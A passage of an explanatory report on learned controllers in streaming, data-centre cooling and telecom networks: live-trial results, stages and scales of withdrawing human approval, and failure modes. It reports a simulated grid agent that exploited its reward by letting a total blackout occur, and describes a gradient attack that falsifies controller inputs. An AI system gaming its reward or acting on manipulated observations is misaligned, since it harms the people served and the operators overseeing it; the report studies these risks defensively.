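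Even very large trials can leave doubt about whether a learned controller outperforms the rules it would replace. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a week-long test on over 30 million Facebook video sessions, in which a learned policy raised the average data rate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. Yan and colleagues consider the change in stalls too small to distinguish from noise.

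### Later results on Puffer

Reinforcement learning has since done much better on the same website. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, trained a controller called Gelato in a simulator that replayed 40,000 recordings of Puffer connections. Slow connections account for most stalls but are rare in such recordings, so a controller trained on a random selection gets little practice with them. The researchers grouped similar recordings and drew from the groups more evenly.

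Gelato then ran alongside other controllers on the live website for a year, with 58.9 years of video streamed in total. It spent 81% less time stalled than the buffer-based rule and delivered slightly better picture quality. It also stalled 78% less than a version of Fugu last trained in February 2019. The age of that version probably made little difference. According to *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024), retraining Fugu daily for almost three years reduced stall time by only about 4% compared with never retraining it.

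A policy trained in simulation can beat a good simple rule by a wide margin on real connections. Better sampling of the training recordings explains only part of Gelato's advantage, since a version trained on randomly chosen recordings also did well. Mistakes in streaming are minor, however, because a bad choice affects one viewer for a few seconds and the controller can correct it with the next chunk.

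### Learning inside production systems

Rawat reviews confirmed uses of reinforcement learning across industries and finds that companies confine it to narrow, well-instrumented components. The surrounding system usually worked well before reinforcement learning was added, and most of it stays in place.

| System | What the learned part sets | Reported result | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
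| Meta's advertising bids | The settings of an existing bidding controller | Performance up by 0.16–0.17% | Two week-long A/B tests |
| DiDi's ride-hailing service | The value of having a driver in each place, for use by an existing matching algorithm | Driver income up by 1.3% | Old and new methods alternating every three hours in five cities |
| YouTube's video compression | One compression setting per frame | 4% less data | Company figures for part of its live traffic |
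| Alibaba's stock replenishment | A target stock level for each product | Stock held for one to two days less, with no more shortages | A simulation of the old system |

Meta's existing bidding controller has about two dozen adjustable parameters. For two weeks, Meta made small random changes to bids on a fraction of its traffic, which reduced performance on that traffic by about half a percent. It trained neural networks on the resulting records, used the networks to find better values for the controller's parameters, and then discarded the networks. The gain was over 0.5% in Meta's simulator and about a third of that in live tests, each covering roughly 50 billion ad impressions.

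Live trials can also mislead when they are too small. Alibaba tested a learned bidder for ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, and purchases per unit of advertising cost rose by 35%. When a thousand competing advertisers used the same method, the gain was 6%. A trial in one cell of a mobile network could similarly overstate a controller's benefit if neighbouring cells still follow the old rule.

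Rawat puts gains in live use at between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, compared with tens of percent or more in simulations and tests on historical data. Some of the survey's own cases are exceptions, including DeepMind and Google's cooling trials and a pilot at five hotels that raised revenue per room by 11.8%. Companies choose which results to publish, so unsuccessful trials are probably missing from the record.

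None of the survey's confirmed cases is a mobile network, a power grid or a cloud scheduler. Microsoft's Deoxys and Meta's fan control are closer to those systems, and they too use learning only for a narrow task.

### Why learned controllers are still rare

Khilji and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is institutional. In their view, journals and reviewers reward gains over whichever baselines are convenient, so papers accumulate without establishing whether learning helps. They want researchers to test against controllers that operators use, specify disturbances in advance and publish negative results. Puffer supports their case. It gave researchers a shared live system and a strong simple rule to beat, and within a few years reinforcement learning went from no clear advantage on that system to a large one.

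Khilji and colleagues' argument explains why outsiders cannot tell which controllers work, but it explains operators' choices less convincingly. Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba have tested controllers on their own systems, without having to rely on academic benchmarks, and they mostly use learning for limited jobs. Khilji and colleagues also re-examined only three systems, two of them by overlapping teams, and did not study how reviewers make decisions.

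The failed predictions do not rule out the technical explanation, because the simulators left out many conditions that might cause trouble. The emulator-trained version of Fugu failed on real connections, which is direct evidence that such omissions matter. Companies also limit learning because mistakes are expensive. Meta keeps under-trained bidding policies away from live traffic, where even a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours.

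Cost best explains which organisations use learned controllers. Khilji and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where ordinary rules already work well, so the benefit rarely covers the cost of running a learned component. Rawat advises companies to put most of their effort into logging, safeguards, monitoring and retraining. If this work costs $500,000 a year and the controller saves 1% of the computing bill, the controller pays for itself only when the bill is over $50 million a year. Almost all the deployments in Rawat's survey come from a handful of very large companies.

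Smaller operators cannot easily run trials large enough to detect a 1% gain, so they have to rely on published comparisons. They therefore have the most to lose when those comparisons test learned controllers against weak baselines.

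## By what stages is human approval withdrawn, and how far have operators got?

A company can hand over its network to a learned controller in stages, letting it watch, then advise, then act with permission and finally act alone. Google moved its data-centre cooling from advice to direct control between 2016 and 2018. Most telecom operators are still in the early stages for most of their work, although some have gone much further with a few narrow tasks.

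### Five stages

For the web service, where a controller decides each minute how many copies to run, the stages look like this.

| Stage | Who decides | Who executes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The old rule or an engineer | The old rule or an engineer | Nobody needs to, because the learned controller's proposals only go into a log |
| Recommendation | An engineer who has seen the proposal | The engineer | The engineer, by ignoring the proposal |
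| Approval of each action | The controller proposes and an engineer consents | The controller | The engineer, by refusing |
| Action within limits under watch | The controller | The controller | An engineer on duty, or an automatic check |
| Action without routine watch | The controller | The controller | An automatic check, or an engineer who responds to an alarm or complaint |

Shadow running, as in VERA's tests, gives the controller real telemetry at no risk to users, but engineers still have to estimate what its proposals would have done.

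At the recommendation stage, the software proposes an action and an engineer decides whether to carry it out, as with TenneT's GridOptions tool. At the approval stage, the software carries out each action itself once an engineer consents.

The biggest change comes between the third stage and the fourth. If the engineer on duty leaves the desk, a third-stage controller, which needs approval, stops acting, but a fourth-stage controller, which works under supervision, carries on. The engineer is now "on the loop" and has to notice a mistake to stop it. At the last stage nobody routinely monitors the controller, so the first sign of a mistake may be an alarm or a customer's complaint.

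One controller can be at several stages at once. A company might let it add copies by itself but require approval before it removes more than three. The company can also move the controller back a stage after a major network change. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) reports a similar sequence from Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange. In his version, software first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinates operations across parts of the network. He argues that operators should earn trust and prove business value at each step rather than treat autonomy as the objective.

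### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Formal scales of automation are much older than learned controllers. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Researchers still use its ten-level scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest practical stage |
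|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Shadow running, from the engineer's point of view |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Recommendation |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Recommendation |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval of each action |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Between approval and action under watch |
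| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action under watch |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action without routine watch |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Action without routine watch |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None, since all five stages leave a way to stop the controller |

Levels 5 and 6 look alike on a screen because in both the computer shows a proposal and waits, but an unanswered proposal lapses at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. A company that replaces an approval button with a two-minute veto has therefore handed control to the computer whenever its staff are busy elsewhere.

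A single number cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a job more than others. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation. On this model, TenneT's tool is highly automated in the first two functions, moderately in the third and hardly at all in the fourth. The researchers were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than the choice of action, and advised leaving more of that choice to people where errors have serious consequences.

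### TM Forum's Levels 0 to 5

Telecom operators use a scale from TM Forum, an industry association. Like the 2000 model, it has a separate entry for each function, but it adds a fifth function, intent, which means setting the goal. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) sets out who performs each function. At Level 0 people do everything, and at Level 1 they share only execution and awareness with software. The higher levels are as follows.

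| Function | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness (what is happening) | Shared | System | System | System |
| Analysis (why) | Shared | Shared | System | System |
| Decision (what to do) | People | Shared | System | System |
| Execution (doing it) | System | System | System | System |
| Intent (the goal) | People | People | Shared | System |
| Where it applies | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | All scenarios |

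At Level 4, software takes over awareness, analysis, decision and execution for selected scenarios, while people still help set the goal. A scenario combines one kind of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network.

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, divides the work in the same way in its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*. The document also states that a decision reviewed by a person prevails over a conflicting one made by the system. This holds at every level, including the fifth.

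3GPP does not specify how people and software work together when they share a function. A shared decision at Level 3 could therefore mean that an engineer approves every action, or only that the engineer can veto actions. Neither scale specifies whether anyone watches a system that decides by itself, so a Level 4 scenario could be at either of the last two practical stages. The European research project AI4REALNET uses an even coarser scale with three levels.

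A system at a higher level can also have more human supervision than one at a lower level. TM Forum describes Level 2 as closed-loop operation of specific units by statically configured rules, and Level 4 as decisions based on prediction, AI models and continuous learning. The Kubernetes autoscaler would be at Level 2 by that description, even when it runs unattended all night. A Level 4 system monitored by a fully staffed control room would have more oversight.

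TM Forum's targets for Level 4 leave plenty of work to people. In fault management, software should automatically process at least 90% of case types, but people still review high-risk commands and visit sites. In wireless optimisation, the target is to close more than 60% of routine jobs automatically. TM Forum planned to concentrate on 20 scenarios from 2025 to 2027 and take on more complex ones from 2028 to 2030.

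### How Google's cooling system gained direct control

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff vetted the recommendations and implemented them by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the staff learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that acting on its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The staff wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

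They complained about the workload but did not argue that checking had become unnecessary. The later version of the system acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so spending two minutes checking each set of actions would take more than nine and a half hours a day.

By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, with staff supervising. It works in a cycle:

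1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The system selects the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfy its safety constraints.
4. The data centre's local control system checks these actions against its own constraints and then carries them out.

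Google moved from software that recommended actions to software that took them itself, within limits and under supervision. Gamble and Gao describe no intermediate period in which staff approved each action before the software carried it out.

### Eight safeguards and a narrower range

Google gave up the human check on each action, and Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that the new system relies on:

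1. **Uncertainty estimation.** The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. **Two-layer verification.** The cloud software checks its chosen actions against limits that the staff have defined, and the local control system checks them again against its own.
3. **Continuous monitoring.** Software watches for any breach of the safety constraints while the system runs.
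4. **Constant communication.** The cloud software and the equipment in the building stay in contact.
5. **Automatic failover.** If the system breaches a constraint, the cooling returns to a neutral state.
6. **Smooth transfer.** The change of control happens gradually, to avoid a sudden jolt to the equipment.
7. **Rules as a backup.** The conventional rules on site can take over whenever the learned controller stops.
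8. **Human override.** Staff can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority.

The first two mechanisms check an action before it is taken, replacing part of what the staff used to do. They can only catch problems that someone has anticipated or predictions that the model marks as uncertain. An action could pass both checks and still waste energy if the prediction was wrong but its estimated uncertainty was low. The override covers some of the remaining cases, if someone notices the problem.

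Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Suppose a cooling plant can safely supply water at 6 to 14 degrees, but the controller may choose only temperatures from 8 to 12. It will miss any savings available at 13 degrees, but a bad prediction can do less damage. Gamble and Gao acknowledged this trade-off and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

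When direct control launched, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% lower than before AI control. Nine months later, it was about 30% lower. These figures exclude the electricity used by the servers.

Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to training data, which increased from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. One staff member was surprised that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But a comparison with past performance cannot separate the effects of learning from those of changes in weather, computing load or equipment.

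### What followed in data centres

Later trials of direct control mostly found savings closer to Google's first figure than to its last, 30%. Savings were between about 9% and 21% in DeepMind and Google's 2022 trials and with Zhan and colleagues' server-room controller. These results come from other buildings and measure slightly different things, so they do not refute the 30% figure. They also do not show whether Google ever widened the limits on its original system.

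Cooling controllers act without human approval on settings that they can soon adjust again, but some decisions that change nodes no longer need approval either. Deoxys chooses which repair to make, and agents make routine fixes in Azure's network. In both systems, people handle only the unusual cases.

Automation has spread to the networks that connect data centres. Amazon's cloud division described its fibre network as largely autonomous in January 2026, and Google Cloud is also aiming for full automation, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture: 79% of telcos still at Level 0/1 network automation*. The largest cloud companies are ahead of telecom operators in automating their networks, although they still have outages. This may be partly because they design much of their own equipment and software, while telecom operators usually have to combine products from several suppliers.

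### How far telecom operators have got

TM Forum validates individual scenarios. In June 2026 it reported 40 validations for 17 operators (Telecoms Tech News, 2026), and in November it awarded more than 35 at an event in Asia (*TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas*, 2026). Surveys of whole companies show much less progress.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Result |
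|---|---|---|
| TM Forum validations, June 2026 | Individual scenarios | 40 validations for 17 operators |
| TM Forum survey, March 2026 | Whole companies, according to 125 people at 80 of them | 21% at Level 3 or above |
| Accenture survey, early 2026 | Whole companies, according to telecom executives | 79% at Level 0 or 1 |

The validations and the surveys are consistent because a validation covers one scenario, while a survey answer covers everything a company runs. TM Forum recognises eleven kinds of work, from planning to fault management. An operator with six network domains, such as radio, core and optical transport, would therefore have up to 66 combinations of work and domain. If two of these were at Level 4 and the other 64 at Level 2, the average would be about 2.1. The operator could truthfully announce two Level 4 validations and report Level 2 in a survey.

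A validated scenario can also score below Level 4. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the evaluation, lists validated scores of 3.6 and 3.8 in *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks*. The Thai operator AIS, for example, had a validated score of 3.2 for fault management in its radio network in October 2024 and 3.8 a year later. Telecoms Tech News, however, treats the 40 validated scenarios as having reached Level 4.

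The number of operators depends on what is counted as an operator. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reports that 21 "operator networks" received 35 certificates at a single event, while the June total includes only 17 operators. China Mobile's provincial subsidiaries receive their own scores, which may explain part of the difference.

The two surveys are harder to reconcile. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while Accenture places most at Level 0 or 1. The surveys had different respondents, who judged their own companies. Accenture's *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), based on a survey of 250 executives, does not explain the difference. It describes most operators as in the "intermediate stages" of the scale, and it calls levels four to five "conditional to highly autonomous", which are TM Forum's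 names for Levels 3 and 4. If some respondents used one set of names and some the other, their answers would differ even for identical networks.

Other estimates fall between these two or are closer to Accenture's. Bain puts most operators at Levels 1 to 2 across all their work. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* found that 6% of operators report having a highly autonomous network, TM Forum's name for Level 4. By any of these estimates, few operators have reached Level 4 across the whole company.

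Progress has also been slower than operators expected. TM Forum's *GB1059 Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) v1.0.0*, introduced in 2024, reports that nearly 60% of respondents to the forum's latest survey at the time expected to reach at least Level 3 within three years. By March 2026, 21% had done so, up from 19% a year earlier. With 125 respondents, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so it is unclear whether the share rose. Most operators (81%) aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, but only 22% of Accenture's respondents expected to reach Level 4 by then, and another 10% expected Level 5.

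### Which tasks operators hand over first

Operators have got much further with some tasks than with others. Bain analysed the self-assessments of 45 operators and found average scores of 3.9 for both saving energy and service assurance (keeping a service up to standard), 2.7 for fault management, and 1.9 for changing the network's equipment or configuration. These averages probably overstate the industry's progress, because early adopters start with the easier tasks and operators need not assess the others.

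Bain blames the low score for network changes on old support systems, equipment from several suppliers and data split between departments. The order also matches how easily an operator can reverse each action. A cell that went to sleep to save energy can wake again when traffic returns, but a faulty configuration change can cut off the equipment that engineers would use to correct it.

Organisation is a further obstacle. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of operators have trouble integrating the layers of an autonomous network and see no clear path to a complete Level 4 design. Separate teams often handle new orders, activation and service quality, so no team controls a whole loop. Many projects never get past a trial. Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) describes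 operators whose automation looks compelling in controlled environments but cannot move into live production.

### One validated scenario in Australia

In June 2026 NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first Level 4 validation from TM Forum. The validation covers service assurance for a single service in NBN Co's fixed wireless network, which connects homes by radio where there is no cable. A key use is managing atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and can slow connections.

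According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, an AI agent turns a goal for the service into specific tasks. The system monitors the network, predicts when performance will fall, and identifies the services that will suffer and the cause. It then generates and evaluates possible remedies, carries one out, and can reverse the change automatically. People do not intervene "in the standard operational flow". TM Forum assessed the system in eight areas of capability and gave it the highest grade in all of them, for a score of 4.0.

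The fixed wireless network covers 800,000 homes and businesses, but the validation does not apply to repairs, planning and upgrades there, or to NBN Co's fibre network. DNB, Malaysia's wholesale 5G operator, needed separate validations for different scenarios. Its first Level 4 validation was for service assurance (TelecomDrive, *DNB, Ericsson secure TM Forum’s validation of Level 4 Autonomy*), and it needed another for fault management in the radio network (Tanner, *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*).

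The phrase "standard operational flow" also excludes the cases that the system hands to a person, and Ericsson does not state how common these are. If there were 1,000 weather events a year and the system passed 2% of them to staff, they would deal with 20, probably including some of the worst. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking an operator what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. It also cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions. Forbes and colleagues likewise consider human oversight essential for exceptions and strategic decisions at Level 4.

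### What the evaluation tool measures

A validation starts with a questionnaire about which parts of the work software performs. The resulting grade measures how much an operator has automated, not how often the software is right. Two systems could both score 4.0 even if one made ten times as many needless changes as the other.

The grades are also uncertain. In its March 2026 report, TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, and it is working on improvements. Operators fill in the tool themselves, and TM Forum has validated only some of the results. Small differences, such as 3.6 versus 3.8, are therefore less reliable than large ones. Subjective answers alone are unlikely to produce the two-point gap between saving energy and changing the network.

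Operators have asked for firmer evidence. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* reports that participants at an industry meeting accepted that Level 4 results would be trusted only if backed by data from real deployments, such as repair times, energy efficiency and service availability. In March 2026 TM Forum agreed with CAICT, a Chinese research institute, to let operators in China validate Level 4 on live networks. Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026) describes the partnership as the first of its kind.

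### Claimed savings and measured ones

Operators often justify higher levels of autonomy by the money or time saved, but the figures come from very different sources. Fierce Network relays those for China Mobile and Telkomsel, an Indonesian operator, from TM Forum's March report. The T-Mobile figure comes from the company's chief technology officer. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* gives the results for TDC NET, a Danish operator.

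| Company | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Over 30% less back-office maintenance labour and 30% shorter repair times | Company claim for its operations centres |
| Telkomsel | 12.6% less lost wireless traffic and a 6% improvement in repair times | Measured in a regional trial |
| TDC NET | About 5% less energy per gigabyte | Production result for one part of the network |
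| T-Mobile | About 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm | Count of actions, with no measure of benefit |
| Operators in Accenture's survey | 30% lower running costs by 2030 | Expectation |

The measured changes are mostly smaller than the claimed or expected ones, much as learned controllers tend to show smaller gains in live trials than in simulations. The comparison is rough because each company measured something different. China Mobile's savings could plausibly be larger, since it runs far more of its network at a high level of autonomy than Telkomsel did in one trial. But new equipment or a reorganisation at the same time could also have reduced labour.

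TDC NET's result is the most specific. Ericsson's software predicts demand and reduces the power that radio cells use, and it has run on the live network since May 2024. The company estimates that it saved 800 megawatt-hours, since the saving cannot be measured directly. To check the estimate, TDC NET could leave a random sample of similar cells under the old settings, as Microsoft did with servers in its trial of Deoxys.

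The T-Mobile figure of 30,000 antenna adjustments comes from Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when more than a million customers in the United States lost power. The company's autonomous network made the adjustments to keep as many people connected as possible. At one minute each, approving them all would have taken 500 hours of an engineer's time, which was hardly an option. The figure does not show how many customers stayed connected because of the adjustments, or how many adjustments only corrected earlier ones.

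## How do learned controllers fail, alone and in combination?

A single learned controller can fail in five main ways, most of which also affect fixed rules.

| Failure | How it happens | Does it affect fixed rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Yes, when conditions differ from those the author foresaw, but engineers can predict the rule's response |
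| Late or missing telemetry | The controller corrects a problem it has already solved | Yes, sometimes more severely |
| Reward error | The score improves while something it leaves out gets worse | A rule can have a bad target, but only training searches for ways to exploit one |
| Harmful exploration | The controller tries a bad action to learn its effect | No, unless engineers experiment with the rule |
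| Manipulated observations | Someone falsifies the measurements | Yes, but engineers can calculate the effect on a simple rule |

### Unfamiliar conditions

A neural network computes an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the action alone doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar. Suppose a learned autoscaler runs 10 copies of a service at 60% processor use, and the load triples. If it never needed more than 15 copies in training, it may stop at 15 while the queue grows. The Kubernetes rule works at any scale because it multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of measured use to target use. With a target of 60% and readings capped at 100%, it goes from 10 copies to 17 and then to 29, where it stops because average use is 62%, close to the target.

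A version of Fugu trained on an emulated network did worse than every other controller on real connections. Averages can hide this kind of failure. When Khilji and colleagues made very long jobs more common, the scheduler Decima kept its average lead over a simple rule, but most of that lead came from a few runs, and Decima was ahead in only 16 of 30. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) deliberately searched for bad conditions and found much larger losses, of 43–64%.

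### Late and missing measurements

Suppose a service has ten copies and needs twelve, and its controller can add or remove one copy a minute. If each reading shows the result of the previous decision, the controller adds two copies and stops. The table shows what happens if each reading is two minutes older.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
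| Copies in the reading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Copies after the decision | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The service has enough copies by minute 2, but the readings don't show this until minute 5, when 14 copies are running. The same delay then causes the controller to remove too many. The number of copies keeps swinging between 10 and 14 every ten minutes, although demand never changes.

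The threshold rule that Khilji and colleagues tested failed this way when its measurements were ten seconds old. It worked with delays of two seconds or less and broke down at delays of about five seconds or more. Their Kubernetes-style controller avoided the collapse in all eight configurations tested, including four without its five-minute waiting period. A learned controller can avoid the problem if its state includes its own recent actions, which show that extra copies are already on the way. But training only on fresh measurements would not reward it for taking those copies into account.

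The same pattern has occurred on a live system that followed written rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes its October 2025 outage in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. New servers entered service before their network settings had arrived. Health checks on working equipment alternately failed and passed, so the automation repeatedly removed that equipment from service and put it back. This extra work delayed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Engineers restored the capacity by switching off the automatic failover.

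A fallback for missing data may not help when the data is wrong. AWS had designed its customer support website to bypass an internal account system if that system's responses failed. During the outage, the account system returned invalid data instead, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

### Rewards that hide a loss

A reward based on average speed can rise while a minority of users loses almost all of theirs. Suppose 100 users have equally fast connections, and a new policy makes 95 of them 10% faster but cuts the other five to 1% of their former speed. Average speed rises by about 4.5%. If the reward is instead the sum of the natural logarithms of the speeds, the 95 small gains add 9.1 and the five large losses subtract 23.0, so the new policy scores lower than the old one.

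Switching off lightly used cells in a mobile network involves a milder form of this trade-off. In *ONDT* (2026), which presents a digital twin of a radio network, a learned model saved about 35% of energy on average. But the rate of throughput outage, when users get less speed than they need, rose by three to four percentage points.

Written rules can make the same trade. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz et al., 2026) simulated a rule-based energy saver with cell sites and traffic patterns from Deutsche Telekom's network. Power use fell by 28%, while the share of users who did not get the full speed they requested rose from 9.3% to 13.1%. Most of these users stayed connected. But a network-wide percentage cannot show whether the same people are affected every night, for example because they live near the edge of a cell that often switches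 off.

Training makes reward errors worse because it searches for whatever behavior scores well. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent on a simulated grid of 14 substations. When they rewarded it for minimizing cascading failures, it often let a single catastrophic failure black out the whole grid, because a blacked-out grid has no further failures to count. After seeing this in simulation, the researchers rewarded survival time instead, which also greatly reduced cascading failures.

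### Exploration on a live system

A controller that learns by trial and error must sometimes take actions that look worse than the alternatives. Suppose the autoscaler makes one decision a minute, and 5% of the time it chooses at random among adding a copy, removing one and making no change. It will remove a copy at random about 24 times a day. If each removal raises the share of late requests from 4% to 30% for one minute, the daily average rises by about 0.4 percentage points. An operator might accept that increase but refuse to let a controller reboot servers at random 24 times a day.

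In the known live cases, exploration did real but limited harm. Meta's random changes to advertising bids reduced performance on the affected traffic by about half a percent, and Microsoft's Narya experiments gave some servers an inferior treatment for weeks. Both companies restricted their experiments. In the grid simulator, by contrast, learning agents' random early mistakes often left the grid unable to recover. Khilji and colleagues list exploration among the risks of learned control, especially where actions are irreversible, but do not test it.

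A policy that stops learning before deployment avoids the risk of learning in operation but cannot adapt. In Khilji and colleagues' tests, the learned autoscaler handled late measurements better than the threshold rule only while it kept learning.

### Manipulated observations

An attacker who can alter telemetry can influence a controller without touching the controller itself. A common method, the fast gradient sign method, changes the inputs x of a neural network to

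x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

where L measures how far the network's output is from its original choice, and ∇L shows how L responds to each input. The attacker moves every input by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction pushes the network away from that choice. Many tiny changes, each of which might pass for measurement noise, can together change the decision.

Khilji and colleagues used this method, with ε = 0.05, to produce the misleading inputs that often changed the scheduler DeepRM's preferred action but hardly affected its average results. A similar attack changed the learned autoscaler's decision in 21% of steps, with little effect on the total cost. The attack on DeepRM did no more damage when the researchers cut the number of jobs it could choose from to three, which counts against one possible explanation for its result, that it usually had many almost equally good actions to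 choose from. At ε = 0.2, one DeepRM run never finished.

In Peter and Korkali's simulation, an opponent physically attacked the grid by disconnecting power lines. Starting with two failed lines, the grid survived for 99 of 100 steps with the agent and 37 without it. But the opponent never falsified the agent's measurements, so the test does not show how the agent would respond to a false report that an overloaded line was safe.

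False readings can also mislead a fixed rule. If the Kubernetes autoscaler's target is 60% utilization and an attacker makes ten busy copies appear to run at 30%, the rule will cut them to five. An engineer can calculate this effect and set a minimum number of copies. For a neural network, no simple formula links the size of a false reading to the size of the mistake.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

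Controllers that work well alone can interfere with each other. Open radio networks, known as O-RAN, make this more likely because an operator can install control programs from different suppliers. Programs called xApps run control loops of 10 milliseconds to one second, and rApps run slower ones. Both kinds may be learned or rule-based. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, distinguishes three types of conflict (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024, *PACIFISTA*).

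| Conflict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Programs set the same parameter | One raises a cell's transmission power and another lowers it |
| Indirect | Programs set different parameters with an observable link between their effects | One tilts an antenna and another changes when phones switch cells, and both move the boundary between cells |
| Implicit | Programs set different parameters that interfere through a link nobody can observe directly | One protects service quality for a group of users, another limits handovers between cells, and performance falls unexpectedly |

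Researchers disagree on the line between indirect and implicit conflicts. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, criticise studies that call a conflict implicit when two parameters affect the same performance measure, a case the O-RAN Alliance treats as indirect. They define an implicit conflict as one that arises through a link missing from the operator's records. Once someone records the link, the conflict becomes indirect. A conflict's type therefore depends partly on what the operator knows, which makes counts of each type hard to compare between studies.

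### An energy saver against a load balancer

Suppose three neighbouring cells, A, B and C, have equal capacity. An energy-saving controller switches off C when C's load falls below 15%, and switches it back on when the average load of A and B exceeds 70%. A load balancer moves users from busy cells to quiet ones.

| Step | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 10% | The energy saver orders C to switch off, while the load balancer starts moving users onto it |
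| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | C switches off, and its users move to A and B |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | Off | The energy saver wakes C because its neighbours are above 70% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% | C is below 15%, so the energy saver orders it off again while the load balancer refills it |

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Users who account for over a quarter of the traffic move onto C and have to leave moments later, and some may lose their connection. Both programs have accurate measurements and follow their instructions. The conflict is indirect because the programs control different parameters that affect the same cell loads.

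The energy saver could send the load balancer a warning before it switches a cell off. *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024) describes a "FORBID" policy that lists the cells about to switch off, so that the traffic-steering program moves users out of them. In the example, this would prevent the pointless move of users onto C. But A and B would still reach 75% and wake C again, so the operator would also have to raise the wake-up threshold to, say, 80%.

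Kryszkiewicz and colleagues' energy saver uses a timer that stops a cell and its neighbours from changing state for a fixed period after the cell switches on or off. In the example, the load balancer would then have time to bring C up to 50%, and C would stay on, ending both the cycle and the energy saving. Their design also has a slower program that adjusts the thresholds to keep the share of underserved users close to a target. In the simulation, this program first let about 80% of the cells that could sleep switch off, overshot the target and had to wake some of them. The share then stayed fairly close to the target.

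### Measured conflicts

Brach del Prever and colleagues (2024) measured a direct conflict between two xApps on Colosseum, an emulator for wireless networks. One assigned users more blocks of radio capacity to maximise throughput, while the other assigned the same users fewer blocks to save energy. Alone, the first delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the second used about 5 of the 50 blocks. When they ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the first xApp achieved alone, and the network used more blocks than the second did alone, so neither met its goal. Even xApps with similar goals could reduce throughput by 16% when run together.

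How often each program acts also matters. In a direct conflict, the most recent instruction applies until the next one arrives. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, therefore estimate each program's influence as

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ(1/τⱼ)

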